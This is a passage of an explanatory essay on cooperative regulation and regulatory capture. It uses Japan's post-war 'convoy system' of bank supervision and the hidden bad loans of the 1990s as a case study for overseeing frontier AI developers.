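# Cooperative regulation and the risk of capture: Japan's bank supervision and the oversight of AI

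## What is cooperative regulation, and what counts as capture?

Cooperative regulation is oversight that relies mainly on dialogue, shared information and persuasion, with penalties in reserve or absent. For example, a mine inspector might talk a manager through a ventilation fault and go to court only if the manager ignores the advice, or a bank supervisor might settle problems in private meetings. Under the alternative, regulation by fixed rules and penalties, the law specifies what a firm must do and the regulator punishes the breaches it finds. Critics of the cooperative approach worry most about regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry's influence steadily shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

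The question arises for artificial intelligence because governments in late 2026 rely heavily on the cooperation of frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies know far more about their models than governments do. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), accept that regulators need the industry's technical knowledge but warn that contact with the industry can lead to capture. AI oversight is too new to have a long record, but Japanese bank supervision has one. For decades after the Second World War, the Ministry of Finance ran a "convoy system", which held all banks to a pace the weakest could keep and let none fail. That ended with the crisis of 1997–98, and the reforms that followed make it possible to compare supervision in the same country before and after.

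### Why regulators cooperate

Regulators cooperate with firms first of all because they need information that only firms can provide. When Firestone tyres began to blow out on American roads, the federal traffic safety agency had to work out how far heat, underinflation, the tyres' design or production, or the vehicles were to blame. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) uses the case to show that regulators typically lack detailed knowledge of how a business operates, what could go wrong and what a remedy would cost. The regulated firm is often the best source. Firms volunteer information that makes them look good, but regulators also need information that firms would rather withhold, and a firm that reveals what its industry wants kept quiet can expect its rivals to punish it. The paper therefore defends some informal, less visible contact between officials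 and individual companies. This privacy makes firms more willing to talk, but it also keeps outsiders from checking what the regulator does with the information.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite gives further reasons to use persuasion. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, he argues that where technology changes quickly, detailed regulations fall behind practice, so inspectors have to rely on persuasion. Persuasion also saves time, because an inspectorate that prosecutes every violation spends its time in court instead of in the mines. Heavy punishment also alienates managers who would have obeyed the law simply because it is the law. They start looking for loopholes, officials write ever more specific rules to close them, and inspectors end up pursuing small, visible violations while the underlying problems go unattended.

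Braithwaite does not rely on persuasion alone, because he expects firms that obey only out of self-interest to exploit a regulator who never punishes. He proposes an "enforcement pyramid", which resembles the tit-for-tat strategy in game theory. The regulator starts with persuasion at the base and moves up only when a firm will not comply, first to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally its revocation. Most regulation happens at the base because firms know the regulator can escalate.

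The steps in the middle matter as much as the top. A regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down can rarely use it, because the public and politicians would not stand for it, so its threats are not very credible. Braithwaite and colleagues had earlier sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by their enforcement behaviour and found a cluster that held enormous powers but almost never used them. One of these agencies, the Reserve Bank, could take over banks. Braithwaite called them "Benign Big Guns". The study shows that such agencies exist, but its data could not show whether they met their goals.

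Keeping regulators and firms apart also has drawbacks. Tai (2019) points out in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that companies spend money producing information for officials partly because they hope to sway them. A regulator closed to influence would therefore lose much of that information. Reiss (2014) adds that close relations can improve compliance and help an agency avoid unintended harm, and that hostile relations have also done damage. On this view, one should compare a close relationship with the realistic alternatives, which do not include an all-knowing, impartial regulator.

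### How an industry captures its regulator

The best-known account of capture is by the Chicago economist George Stigler, who proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want subsidies from the state, but it may prefer limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products or official price-fixing. In return, it gives political parties the votes and resources they need. The public tolerates this because each voter loses too little to make it worth studying the matter, while the industry gains enough to organise.

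In Stigler's example, American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. He argued that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to the business. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. The exchange he described is mainly between industries and politicians. Later writers extended the idea to officials, who may hope for a well-paid job in the industry or whose agency may depend on it for funds.

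Capture can also come through an agency's dependence on the industry for information, even when no favours are exchanged. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model in which the firm knows the effects of policy and the agency can learn about them only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less effort into self-regulation, because it fears the agency will use the results against it. These findings come from a model rather than measurements of actual agencies, but they suggest why replacing a friendly official with a stern one may not be enough. Dependence on information becomes capture in the full sense when firms exploit it, for instance by sending an agency many complex submissions that it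 lacks the staff to check.

The third route, a shared outlook, is harder to pin down. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why American financial regulators so often sided with banks before 2007 when many seem to have believed they were serving the public. He suggests that people trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those of higher status, and lean towards the views of their social circle. Experiments support these general tendencies. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were also effectively random.

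Such tendencies can develop easily in bank supervision, because officials and bankers are often the same people at different stages of a career. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak also recounts a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff of a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The anecdote is weak evidence, and Kwak acknowledges that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided a regulatory outcome, since officials can nearly always give respectable reasons for what they believe.

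### What someone who alleges capture has to show

Allegations of capture are cheap, and after a disaster they multiply. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and commentators diagnose it far too readily, and they set out three things that a sound diagnosis must contain:

- an account of the public interest in the matter, specific enough that someone could show it to be mistaken;
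- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Proof that an industry gained does not meet this standard, because every regulation moves money around and someone always gains. A motive or a colourful document is not enough either. Historians have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter records one interested man's prediction and does not show that the commission behaved as he expected.

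Carpenter and Moss require strong evidence before they call an agency captured. Stigler had pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss regard the board as probably the closest thing in American history to a proven case of capture, but they still consider the proof of the industry's intent and action incomplete. They concede that their test will miss some real capture, and accept this because they believe false diagnoses are much more common.

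The first part of the test is hard to apply to a financial crisis. Kwak warns that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, and that the fair standard is the public interest as people could have known it at the time. His example is a customer who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which freed Citibank from California's limits, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The timing looks terrible, but one can argue that a bank free of fifty different sets of fee restrictions will lend more cheaply. It is harder to defend another federal agency's decision to let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, which made it look sounder than it was and let it escape extra restrictions.

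Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it "strong" when the public would do better with no regulation at all or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency, and "weak" when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that some weak capture is nearly everywhere. If so, choosing a remedy requires knowing how much harm the capture does, not just that it exists.

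The requirement of intent is hardest to apply to Kwak's shared outlook, because officials can absorb an industry's views without anyone having planned it. Carpenter and Moss make no exception for such cases, and Kwak grants that cultural capture does not always meet their strict definition. He still thinks it is worth guarding against, since rules against bribery don't prevent it. He seems right, because a government designing a new regulator has no reason to wait for the level of proof suited to judging a past one.

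### Lenience without capture

A regulator may go easy on an industry for reasons other than the industry's influence. For example, it may practise forbearance, which means choosing not to enforce a rule or act on a known problem in the hope that the problem will pass. A supervisor may spare a weak bank as a favour to its owners, or because closing it would hurt depositors and cut off local borrowers, and it is hard to tell from outside which reason applies.

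American bank supervision allows an unusually clean comparison because the law assigns federal and state supervisors to the same bank in turn, at fixed intervals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two apply identical rules, and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often. An earlier draft attributed part of the difference to capture. A later summary, *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, instead attributes it to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It reports no support for the idea that officials were lenient to win jobs in banking. Whatever the motive, states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and cleaning up after them cost more.

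Differences in staff and money suggest another innocent explanation, that the regulator lacks the means to act. An agency without enough examiners will miss problems, and one whose only legal power is the drastic one that Braithwaite describes may not use it. An outsider can therefore learn little from counting penalties, because a captured agency, one that lacks the means to act, and a Benign Big Gun may all impose almost none.

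An agency can also look captured when it is following orders from politicians. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 in the Gulf of Mexico, critics accused the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency for offshore drilling, of being a rubber stamp for BP. Inspectors had already reported that some of its employees accepted gifts from the industry and had sexual relationships with people in it. In reply, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argued that most of this misconduct took place in the unit that collected revenue, which worked separately from the safety regulators, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Congress had for years paid attention mainly to the revenue. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary on an interview with the former head of the agency's Gulf office, adds that the agency was doing what members of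 Congress from the region expected when it sped up drilling permits.

This defence does more to clear the officials than the industry. In Stigler's account, an industry gets its favours through politicians, and Carpenter and Moss count the capture of a legislature as capture. Political orders could therefore be a form of capture or an alternative to it, depending on why the politicians gave them, and an agency's own files may not show their reasons.

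### Rules too weak, or rules that keep rivals out

Capture can make regulation stricter or weaker. Stigler and his followers were concerned with regulation that shuts out competitors. In the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations. Trucks that served only one station, and so did not compete with the trains, could carry 14,000 pounds. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They contrast it with "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive.

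A rule can burden small firms without being a result of capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Sam Peltzman's observation that safety rules with real benefits can still favour large companies. Drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. For AI, *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) predicts that laws written specifically for the technology will entrench the biggest companies, while most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried more about rules that are too weak.

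Cooperative regulation is more vulnerable to corrosive capture, and outsiders have more trouble seeing it there. An entry barrier usually leaves a public record, either in a statute or in a count of refused licences. But a supervisor can agree in a private meeting to overlook a bank's losses without changing any rule or publishing anything.

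## How did Japan's convoy system of bank supervision work?

Until the late 1990s, Japan's Ministry of Finance drew up the budget, set tax policy and supervised banks, securities firms and insurers. As a supervisor, it put stability first. That meant protecting even the weakest banks, because households kept most of their savings in deposits and most companies borrowed from banks instead of issuing shares or bonds.

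### Rules that guaranteed a profit

*The Interaction between Financial Regulation and Financial Crisis in Japan* (Kamikawa, 2012) describes how the ministry limited competition. The ministry divided finance into separate lines of business. City banks made short-term loans to large companies, long-term credit banks financed those companies' investments, trust banks ran the trust business, and regional banks, mutual banks and co-operatives lent to smaller firms. Banks could not enter the securities or insurance businesses. The ministry also controlled the entry of new banks, so each group faced few newcomers. In 1991 there were still 12 city banks, 64 regional banks, 68 former mutual banks, seven trust banks and three long-term credit banks, according to *Banking in Japan* (van Rixtel, Wiwattanakantang and colleagues, 2002).

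Banks in the same line of business could not compete much on price either. The government controlled the interest they paid on deposits, and in practice they set their lending rates as a cartel. The margin between the two rates was wide enough to keep the least efficient bank in business, a principle that Milhaupt (1999) calls "survival of the weakest" in *Japan's Experience with Deposit Insurance and Failing Banks*. Better-run banks therefore earned more than they could have in open competition. Milhaupt argues that these extra profits, which economists call rents, also compensated the stronger banks for watching over the weaker ones and rescuing them.

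Banks could still compete on size. They could not offer savers a better rate, but they could open branches closer to savers' homes, and each additional deposit earned the same protected margin. But every new branch needed the ministry's approval, and the ministry rationed approvals, above all for the city banks, which might otherwise have taken the small banks' customers. As a result, according to *The Causes of Japan's Financial Crisis* (Patrick, 1998), all banks grew at about the same rate and their ranking did not change. Rationing also gave the ministry something valuable to offer a bank that did it a favour.

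### A rescue merger, step by step

Some banks got into trouble through bad management despite the protected margin. When one did, the ministry looked for a stronger bank to absorb it and kept the search out of public view. In Milhaupt's account, ministry officials sometimes joined the troubled bank's board, which signalled that the government would not let it fail. With the ministry's support, the bank disclosed as few of its bad loans as it could, and often sold investments to report a profit. The ministry expected the bank's parent or main lender to help, and to let other creditors collect first, even where the law did not require it. The stronger bank then took over the troubled bank's assets and debts, including its deposits.

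Sumitomo, one of the big city banks, absorbed Heiwa Sogo Bank in such a merger in 1986. *Moral Hazard under the Japanese "Convoy" Banking System* (Spiegel, 1999) lists only four notable rescues before 1991, including this one. In Spiegel's model of the convoy, the buyer's gain or loss equals the failed bank's assets minus its debts, plus its "charter value", the future profit that comes with its licence and branches.

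Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a weak bank owes its depositors 100 billion yen, but its loans are worth only 90 billion. If the authorities closed it, somebody would lose 10 billion. Instead, a city bank takes it over, along with its branches. Controlled rates allow the buyer to pay those depositors one percentage point less than it would in open competition, saving it 1 billion yen a year. Over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year, those savings are worth about 12.5 billion today. After covering the 10 billion loss, the buyer gains about 2.5 billion, the depositors get all their money back, and the government spends nothing.

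The money comes from savers, who give up a billion yen of interest every year. They would have given it up at any other bank too, so the merger changed only who collected it. Patrick likewise concludes that savers bore most of the cost of the post-war system, and that the value of the branches more than covered a buyer's losses. But Spiegel considers it unclear whether the early rescues hurt the buyers, and cites other scholars who claim that the ministry used its branch licences to compensate them.

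Taxpayers had little reason to notice any of this, because these mergers did not draw on the deposit insurance fund. Japan set up the fund in 1971, and it paid out nothing until the early 1990s. For most of that time, the corporation that ran it had fewer than ten staff, by Milhaupt's count, and depended on the Bank of Japan for office space. Savers were in much the same position as the American motorists who paid for the oil quotas Stigler described. Each person lost a little, and savers' bank statements did not show the interest that a freer market would have paid.

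Spiegel's model suggests that a policy of never letting banks fail can make them reckless, depending on their charter value, which is what a banking licence is worth. When licences are valuable, a bank has good reason to stay solvent, because it keeps its own licence and may gain from absorbing another bank. Once licences lose their value, taking over failed banks imposes a cost on healthy ones. Banks then put less effort into sound lending than under ordinary deposit insurance, where the authorities close a failed bank and the insurance fund covers the loss.

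### Guidance without legal orders

The ministry ran the convoy mainly through administrative guidance, informal instructions that banks had no legal duty to follow but normally followed. According to the Ministry of Finance's official history of financial administration, *金融行政*, the legal basis for the guidance was not always clear, and people described it as so detailed that it covered how to raise and lower one's chopsticks. The same history attributes the guidance's effectiveness mainly to the ministry's control over branches. A bank that ignored guidance risked being refused permission to open its next branch. Unlike Braithwaite's "Benign Big Guns", the ministry had a mild sanction that it could use all the time.

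The ministry was much more reluctant to use its formal powers. It first issued a business improvement order under the Banking Act in 1988. In *Lessons of the 1997 Financial Crisis in Japan*, an official who had worked in the ministry's Banking Bureau explains that invoking the act would have implied that the bank was in danger and might have raised doubts about its credit. The law also lacked a procedure for restoring a failing bank to health, although it allowed the ministry to suspend a bank's business. In 1957 the government proposed a bill that would have let the minister appoint an administrator to run a failing bank and arrange a merger or sale. The financial industry fought the bill fiercely, and it lapsed.

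This kind of supervision required constant conversation, so the large banks employed MOF-tan (roughly, "people in charge of the Ministry of Finance"), whose job was to cultivate ministry officials. Suzuki (2010), in *A new hypothesis for explaining Japan's prolonged financial slump*, describes almost daily contact, partly to share information and partly to lobby. Banks gave these jobs to elite recruits with backgrounds similar to the officials' own. The Long-Term Credit Bank, for example, hired 53 new graduates in 1986, 43 of them from five leading universities. Kwak would expect a shared outlook to develop in these conditions, and in 1998 the closeness led to arrests for bribery.

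Milhaupt and Miller (1997), in *A Regulatory Cartel Model of Decisionmaking in Japanese Finance*, report that banks and securities firms assigned staff at each level of their hierarchy to keep in daily contact with officials of matching rank. In some sectors, firms also lent employees to the regulator for a year or two, and might continue to pay their salaries. The regulator saved money and gained people who knew the business, while the firms learned what officials were planning and could object before decisions were final. Disputes went first to the industry's own association, then to the responsible bureau, and reached politicians only if officials could not broker a deal.

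Milhaupt and Miller call the arrangement a "regulatory cartel". Firms and officials agreed on the terms of regulation together, and officials then helped enforce them. Firms almost never challenged a rule, since they had helped write it.

### Retirement posts

The relationship continued after officials left the ministry. Under the practice of amakudari, or "descent from heaven", retired officials took senior posts at firms their ministry had overseen. *The role of financial elites in banking supervision in Japan* (Hotori, 2016) traced the careers of all 49 people who headed the ministry's bank inspection department between 1927 and 1998. The ministry commonly arranged a departing senior official's first post, often a seat on the board of a public financial institution. After four to six years, the official moved to a second job, which Hotori treats as the real one. Of the 14 people who headed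 the department between 1965 and 1981, seven ended up at private banks, all as president or vice-president.

Most of the banks that hired these former heads were regional or former mutual banks. Milhaupt and Miller explain that smaller firms generally hired more than their share of retired officials because they lacked the large firms' daily access to officials. A former official brought them contacts and information, and made them look sound to the public. The ministry could offer its staff a comfortable second career and may have gained some control over the banks that worried it most. Hotori found that many of these banks already had problems, often because a family ran them, and that the new president was supposed to modernise the management. Researchers disagree about whether banks with retired officials took more risks, but the practice clearly gave serving officials a personal interest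 in staying on good terms with the industry.

### Generalists who soon moved on

The officials in charge of inspection were seldom specialists in banking. Of the 49 heads of the inspection department in Hotori's study, 37 had studied law at the University of Tokyo. Legal training suited the job as the ministry understood it, since inspectors mostly checked whether a bank had complied with the Banking Act and with administrative guidance. During the American occupation, the ministry began to value knowledge of economics more, but it quietly dropped this policy after 1965. Between 1981 and 1998 the department had 14 heads, who served about 15 months each on average. Four of them came directly from running a regional customs office.

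In March 1989, at the height of the property boom, the ministry had only 295 inspection staff in the whole country, 66 of whom also had another job. The inspection staff also had to certify banks' loan write-offs for tax purposes.

An official who arrived from the customs service and left 15 months later had little chance to form an independent view of a bank's loans. The bankers knew the borrowers and had the files, and their MOF-tan called nearly every day. Frequent moves may have kept individual officials from growing too close to particular banks, but they also left the ministry dependent on the industry for information. The ministry did not depend on the industry for everything it knew, however. Hotori cites a 1996 study by Saito that found several cases where examiners had precise information about a bank but supervisors made little use of it because the government was optimistic about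 the economy.

### Five decades without a bank failure

By the ministry's own standard, the convoy succeeded. For nearly five decades, until Hyogo Bank collapsed in 1995, the authorities let no bank fail openly. Some banks became insolvent, but they merged with other banks, and after the disorder of the immediate post-war years their depositors lost nothing.

Suzuki argues that the private channels did good. A bank close to insolvency cannot safely ask for help in public, because its depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A Japanese bank could tell the ministry in confidence, which gave officials time to act. Milhaupt adds that a bank's collapse would have been especially damaging in Japan, where a company's bank often knew things about it that no other lender did. Both arguments assume that banks reported their troubles promptly and that the ministry then dealt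 with them. The convoy gave banks some reason to report promptly, since they could expect help, but outsiders could not check whether the ministry dealt with the troubles it heard about.

The system also supplied the money for Japan's post-war industrial growth. Companies wanted to invest more than the country saved, and the banks collected household savings cheaply and lent them to companies. A company's main bank monitored its business and stepped in when it got into difficulty. Patrick judges that the system was very safe and good at moving savings into investment, but not very efficient. He thinks savers understood the bargain and were rewarded through rising wages. It is hard to tell how much of the growth to credit to the convoy, because the same rules held back the stock and bond markets, which might have financed some of it.

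### How banks turned to property

The convoy system suited a country short of capital, but by the mid-1970s Japan was no longer short of it. Growth slowed, the private sector began to save more than it wanted to invest, and the government was issuing huge amounts of bonds. Controlled interest rates became hard to defend, and the ministry began to loosen its rules.

The Ministry of Finance loosened some controls much faster than others. Large companies were allowed to raise more money by issuing bonds and shares, including abroad, where the rules were more relaxed, and they borrowed less from banks. The ministry also freed interest rates on deposits in stages, starting with the largest deposits and finishing in 1993 or 1994, depending on the account. Banks were therefore losing their best customers while the cost of their funds rose.

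The big banks wanted to follow their customers into the securities business, but the ministry did not let them set up securities subsidiaries until 1993, and even then it barred the subsidiaries from underwriting share issues. Kamikawa gives several reasons for the delay. Securities firms and trust banks fought to keep the city banks out, and the ministry feared that more competition would bankrupt a firm. It also worried that a bank might push a struggling borrower to sell shares to the public to repay its loan. Regulation by consensus let every group block change, and an advisory council spent about six years on the question. The ministry's history suggests that the council began with basic research because any concrete proposal would have set off protests across the industry.

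Banks remained free to lend against land. Land prices in Japan had risen in every post-war year except the one after the 1973 oil crisis, and many people believed that they could not fall for long. Large banks began lending to small firms they would once have ignored, provided the firms had land as collateral. Lending by finance companies outside the banking system, many of them affiliated with banks, grew from 22 trillion yen in early 1986 to 80 trillion four years later. About 40% of this lending went to property and construction. By 1991, commercial land in the six largest cities cost about four times as much as in 1985.

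Kamikawa calls this uneven loosening "distorted deregulation", following an interpretation by the economists Takeo Hoshi, Anil Kashyap and Tetsuji Okazaki. That interpretation explains well why banks needed new borrowers, but less well why they lent so much or why nobody stopped them. Low interest rates were part of the reason, as the Bank of Japan kept its main rate at 2.5%, then extremely low, from February 1987 to May 1989. Patrick puts more weight on supervision. The ministry removed restrictions that had kept banks safe without building a system to check the risks they could now take, and the banks, which had little capital of their own, expected the ministry to bail them out. These explanations fit together. The old rules had given banks few opportunities to take too much risk, so inspectors had rarely needed to judge whether a bank was doing so.

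Deregulation also made rescue mergers less profitable for the buyer, so the ministry had less and less to offer the strong banks it still expected to rescue weak ones. If competition cuts the buyer's extra margin in the earlier example from one percentage point to half a point, the failed bank's branches are worth only about 6 billion yen, and the buyer loses nearly 4 billion yen on the deal. In a companion paper, *Bank charter value and the viability of the Japanese convoy system*, Spiegel suggests that falling charter values may partly explain why the convoy broke down.

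## How did bank losses stay hidden until the crisis of 1997?

Commercial land prices in Japan's largest cities peaked in September 1990, but the banking crisis did not break out until November 1997. Nine other banking crises in rich countries since 1990 each began within three years of the peak in property prices, according to *The Japanese Banking Crisis* (Himino, 2021). Himino headed Japan's financial regulator when he wrote the book, and he judges the officials of the 1990s less harshly than most authors do. Even so, he writes that for years the published figures covered only a fraction of the banks' non-performing loans, meaning loans whose borrowers were not paying as agreed or were unlikely to repay.

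### What counted as a bad loan in 1992

By early 1992, bankers and officials had begun to realise that the fall in property prices could ruin the banking system. In April the Ministry of Finance published its first figures on the problem, reporting that 21 major banks held 7–8 trillion yen of loans in arrears at the end of March. The ministry put the amount at risk at 2–3 trillion yen, because collateral and guarantees covered the rest. That looked manageable, since the same banks earned about 0.9 trillion yen a year and had paper gains of 17 trillion yen on their shares and other securities.

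Privately, officials thought the problem was several times larger. Himino gives these estimates, all from 1992:

| Estimate | Lenders covered | Trillion yen |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance, published in April | 21 major banks | 7–8 |
| Bank of Japan, private, early in the year | 21 major banks | 21 |
| Bank of Japan, private, early in the year | All banks, including co-operative *shinkin* banks | 29 |
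| Bank of Japan, private, August | Whole banking system | More than 40 |
| Ministry of Finance, private, August | Whole banking system | 50 |
| Ministry of Finance, published in October | 21 major banks | 12.3 |

The private estimates of roughly 30–50 trillion yen covered the whole banking system, while the published figures covered only the largest banks, so part of the gap comes from counting more lenders. But the Bank of Japan's private estimate for the same 21 banks was still more than two and a half times the figure the ministry published in April. That part of the gap comes from what the ministry counted as a bad loan. Its definition left out:

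- loans to borrowers who were unlikely to repay but had not yet fallen behind;
- loans whose borrowers kept up their interest payments only because the bank lent them the money to do so;
- the bad loans of finance companies affiliated with the banks.

The April figure left out losses at finance companies, which was a large omission. Lenders outside the banking system had almost 100 trillion yen of loans outstanding, and banks had supplied about 80% of the money they borrowed. If a property developer stopped paying one of these companies, the loss would eventually reach the banks.

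The ministry had no exact figure to publish because nobody had reviewed the banks' loans one by one, and the private estimates depended heavily on their assumptions. Outsiders had also made estimates. Kamikawa reports that in December 1991 an analyst at Salomon Brothers, an American investment bank, put the large banks' bad loans at 20 trillion yen, or 59 trillion in the worst case. In May 1992 the *Financial Times* reported a range of 42–53 trillion yen for all financial institutions, apparently based on confidential Bank of Japan data. A careful newspaper reader could therefore have known that the official figure was probably too low, but could not have proved it. Officials had good reason to think the figure they published was misleading, and only they could have ordered the inspections needed to produce a better one.

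### Accounts settled in private

The banks' own accounts might have revealed more, but the ministry had a say in those too. According to a May 1992 editorial in the business newspaper *Nikkei*, a few bankers would meet a director at the ministry's Banking Bureau each spring, after the financial year ended in March, and their conversation in effect decided what results their bank would report. From that year's accounts, the newspaper guessed that the ministry had told banks to keep their troubled finance companies from failing by charging them less interest, giving them longer to repay and lending them more, and to cover the cost gradually out of annual profits.

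The editorial was partly guesswork, but other evidence supports it. A senior supervisor told Himino in early 1992 that his message to bankers was "Don't panic. Be patient." In August the ministry published a policy statement that also called for spreading the adjustment over a long period. The ministry hoped that several years of profits and the gains on the banks' shares would cover the losses.

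The accounting rules also helped banks delay reporting losses. A bank that expects to lose money on a loan normally makes a provision, deducting the expected loss from its profits straight away. Japanese banks had to write off only the amounts they could not recover at all. For doubtful loans, provisions above a set ratio of 3% were optional. In January 1999, the authorities told banks to provision about 70% of the part of a doubtful loan not covered by collateral. On an unsecured doubtful loan of 10 billion yen, this would raise the minimum provision from 0.3 billion yen to about 7 billion. Under the old rules, banks also needed the regulators' approval to make provisions, so even a cautious bank could not decide on its own to report losses early.

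Surprise inspections should have provided an independent check, but some ministry officials told banks the dates in advance. Kamikawa explains that the banks' MOF-tan got the dates through their contacts. The banks then had time to prepare.

The failure of two credit unions in late 1994 showed the public how unreliable official accounts of losses could be. Both had been insolvent for some time, and the ministry had underestimated their bad loans. An executive of one of them had also lavished attention on elite ministry officials. The Bank of Japan and the private banks paid for the clean-up, so the ministry did not yet have to ask for taxpayers' money.

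### New loans to pay the interest on old ones

A bank could also keep a loan out of the published figures by lending the borrower the money to pay the interest. Suppose a developer owes a bank 10 billion yen at 3% interest, and its only asset is land now worth 4 billion. The developer cannot pay the 300 million yen in interest due this year. If the bank does nothing, the loan falls into arrears and the bank has to report it. If the bank lends the developer another 300 million, the developer pays on time and the bank records 300 million of interest income. But the developer now owes 10.3 billion, and the bank's likely loss has grown from 6 billion to 6.3 billion. If the bank lends the interest every year for five years, the debt reaches about 11.6 billion yen and the likely loss about 7.6 billion, even if the land holds its value.

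Bankers call this practice "evergreening". Low interest rates made it cheap, because a bank had to lend only a little each year to keep a large loan looking healthy. Banks also had a reason to do it, because every loss they admitted reduced their capital, the shareholders' and other long-term money that absorbs losses. International rules required them to hold a minimum amount of capital relative to their loans.

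Peek and Rosengren (2005), in *Unnatural Selection*, tested whether Japanese banks behaved this way. Japan suited the test because researchers could match companies with each of their lenders, information that is private in many countries. In the working version of the article, Peek and Rosengren (2003) used yearly data for 1993–99 on companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They estimated how the chance that a bank increased its lending to a company over the year depended on the company's health in the previous year, how close the bank's capital was to the required minimum, and ties between the bank and the company. They controlled for the company's size, its industry, its access to the bond market and the state of the economy.

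Companies with low profits and little cash or other liquid assets were more likely to get additional loans. Banks whose reported capital was within two percentage points of the minimum were more likely to increase lending in general, and there was somewhat weaker evidence that they favoured weak companies more than other banks did. The link between poor profits and new loans was strongest at a company's main bank, about six times as strong as at insurers and other non-bank lenders outside the company's business group, where it could not be distinguished from chance.

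Share prices do not support the kinder explanation that banks knew their customers well and lent to those that would recover. In 1996–98, shares of companies whose total loans had increased did about 2.4% worse over the following year than those of other companies, and more than 3% worse where the main bank had increased its lending. It also seems unlikely that lending rose because weak companies asked for more credit, since they could have asked insurers too, and insurers with no ties to them showed no clear tendency to lend them more.

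It is less certain that banks favoured weak companies to protect their reported capital. Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016), in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005)*, reanalysed the original study's data. In this type of statistical model, a single coefficient does not give the combined effect of two factors, so they calculated that effect correctly. Banks short of capital did favour weak companies more strongly, as the original study had found. But banks with more capital also favoured them, and a wish to stay above the minimum capital requirement does not explain this. These banks may have been responding to government pressure or a sense of duty towards old customers, both of which Peek and Rosengren also discuss. Some may have been weaker than they appeared, since banks that did not report their bad loans overstated their capital.

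### The cost to healthy companies

Evergreening hurt the borrowers' competitors as well as the bank's shareholders. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, call a company a "zombie" if it survives on subsidised credit. An insolvent builder that would normally close keeps bidding for contracts and employing workers. This lowers the prices that healthy builders can charge and raises the wages they must pay, so they earn less and have less reason to expand.

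Banks did not reveal which loans they subsidised, so Caballero and colleagues worked it out from interest payments. For each listed company in each year, they calculated the least interest that a very good borrower would have paid on the same debts:

*minimum interest = (short-term prime rate × short-term bank loans) + (average long-term prime rate over five years × long-term bank loans) + (lowest recent convertible-bond rate × bonds)*

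The prime rate is what banks charge their best customers. The study classed a company as a zombie if it paid less interest than this minimum. For example, a company with 10 billion yen of long-term bank loans and no other debt would have a minimum interest bill of 300 million yen if the prime rate averaged 3%. If it paid only 200 million, somebody was probably subsidising it.

Until 1993, between 5% and 15% of listed companies were zombies by this test, but the share was above 25% in every year after 1994. Zombies tended to be smaller, so they held only about 15% of listed companies' assets. The zombie problem was smallest among manufacturers, which faced foreign competition. Zombies' share of assets rose from about 3% in 1981–93 to 10% in 1996–2002 in manufacturing, and from about 4% to 20% in construction.

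Healthy companies invested less and hired fewer people in industries where zombies became more common. Caballero and colleagues estimate that annual investment was 4% to 36% lower, depending on the industry, than if the zombies' share had stayed at its earlier average. They describe such figures as simple extrapolations. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because an industry in deep trouble would tend to have both more failing companies and less investment.

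The test for zombies can be wrong in both directions. It misses companies, like the developer in the earlier example, that pay off old loans with new ones at normal interest rates. It can also count a sound company as a zombie because it negotiated an unusually low rate. When the researchers excluded every company with investment-grade bonds, the zombies' share of assets in 2002 fell from about 15% to 11%. The increase during the 1990s appeared in every version of the measure they tried.

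### The jusen affair

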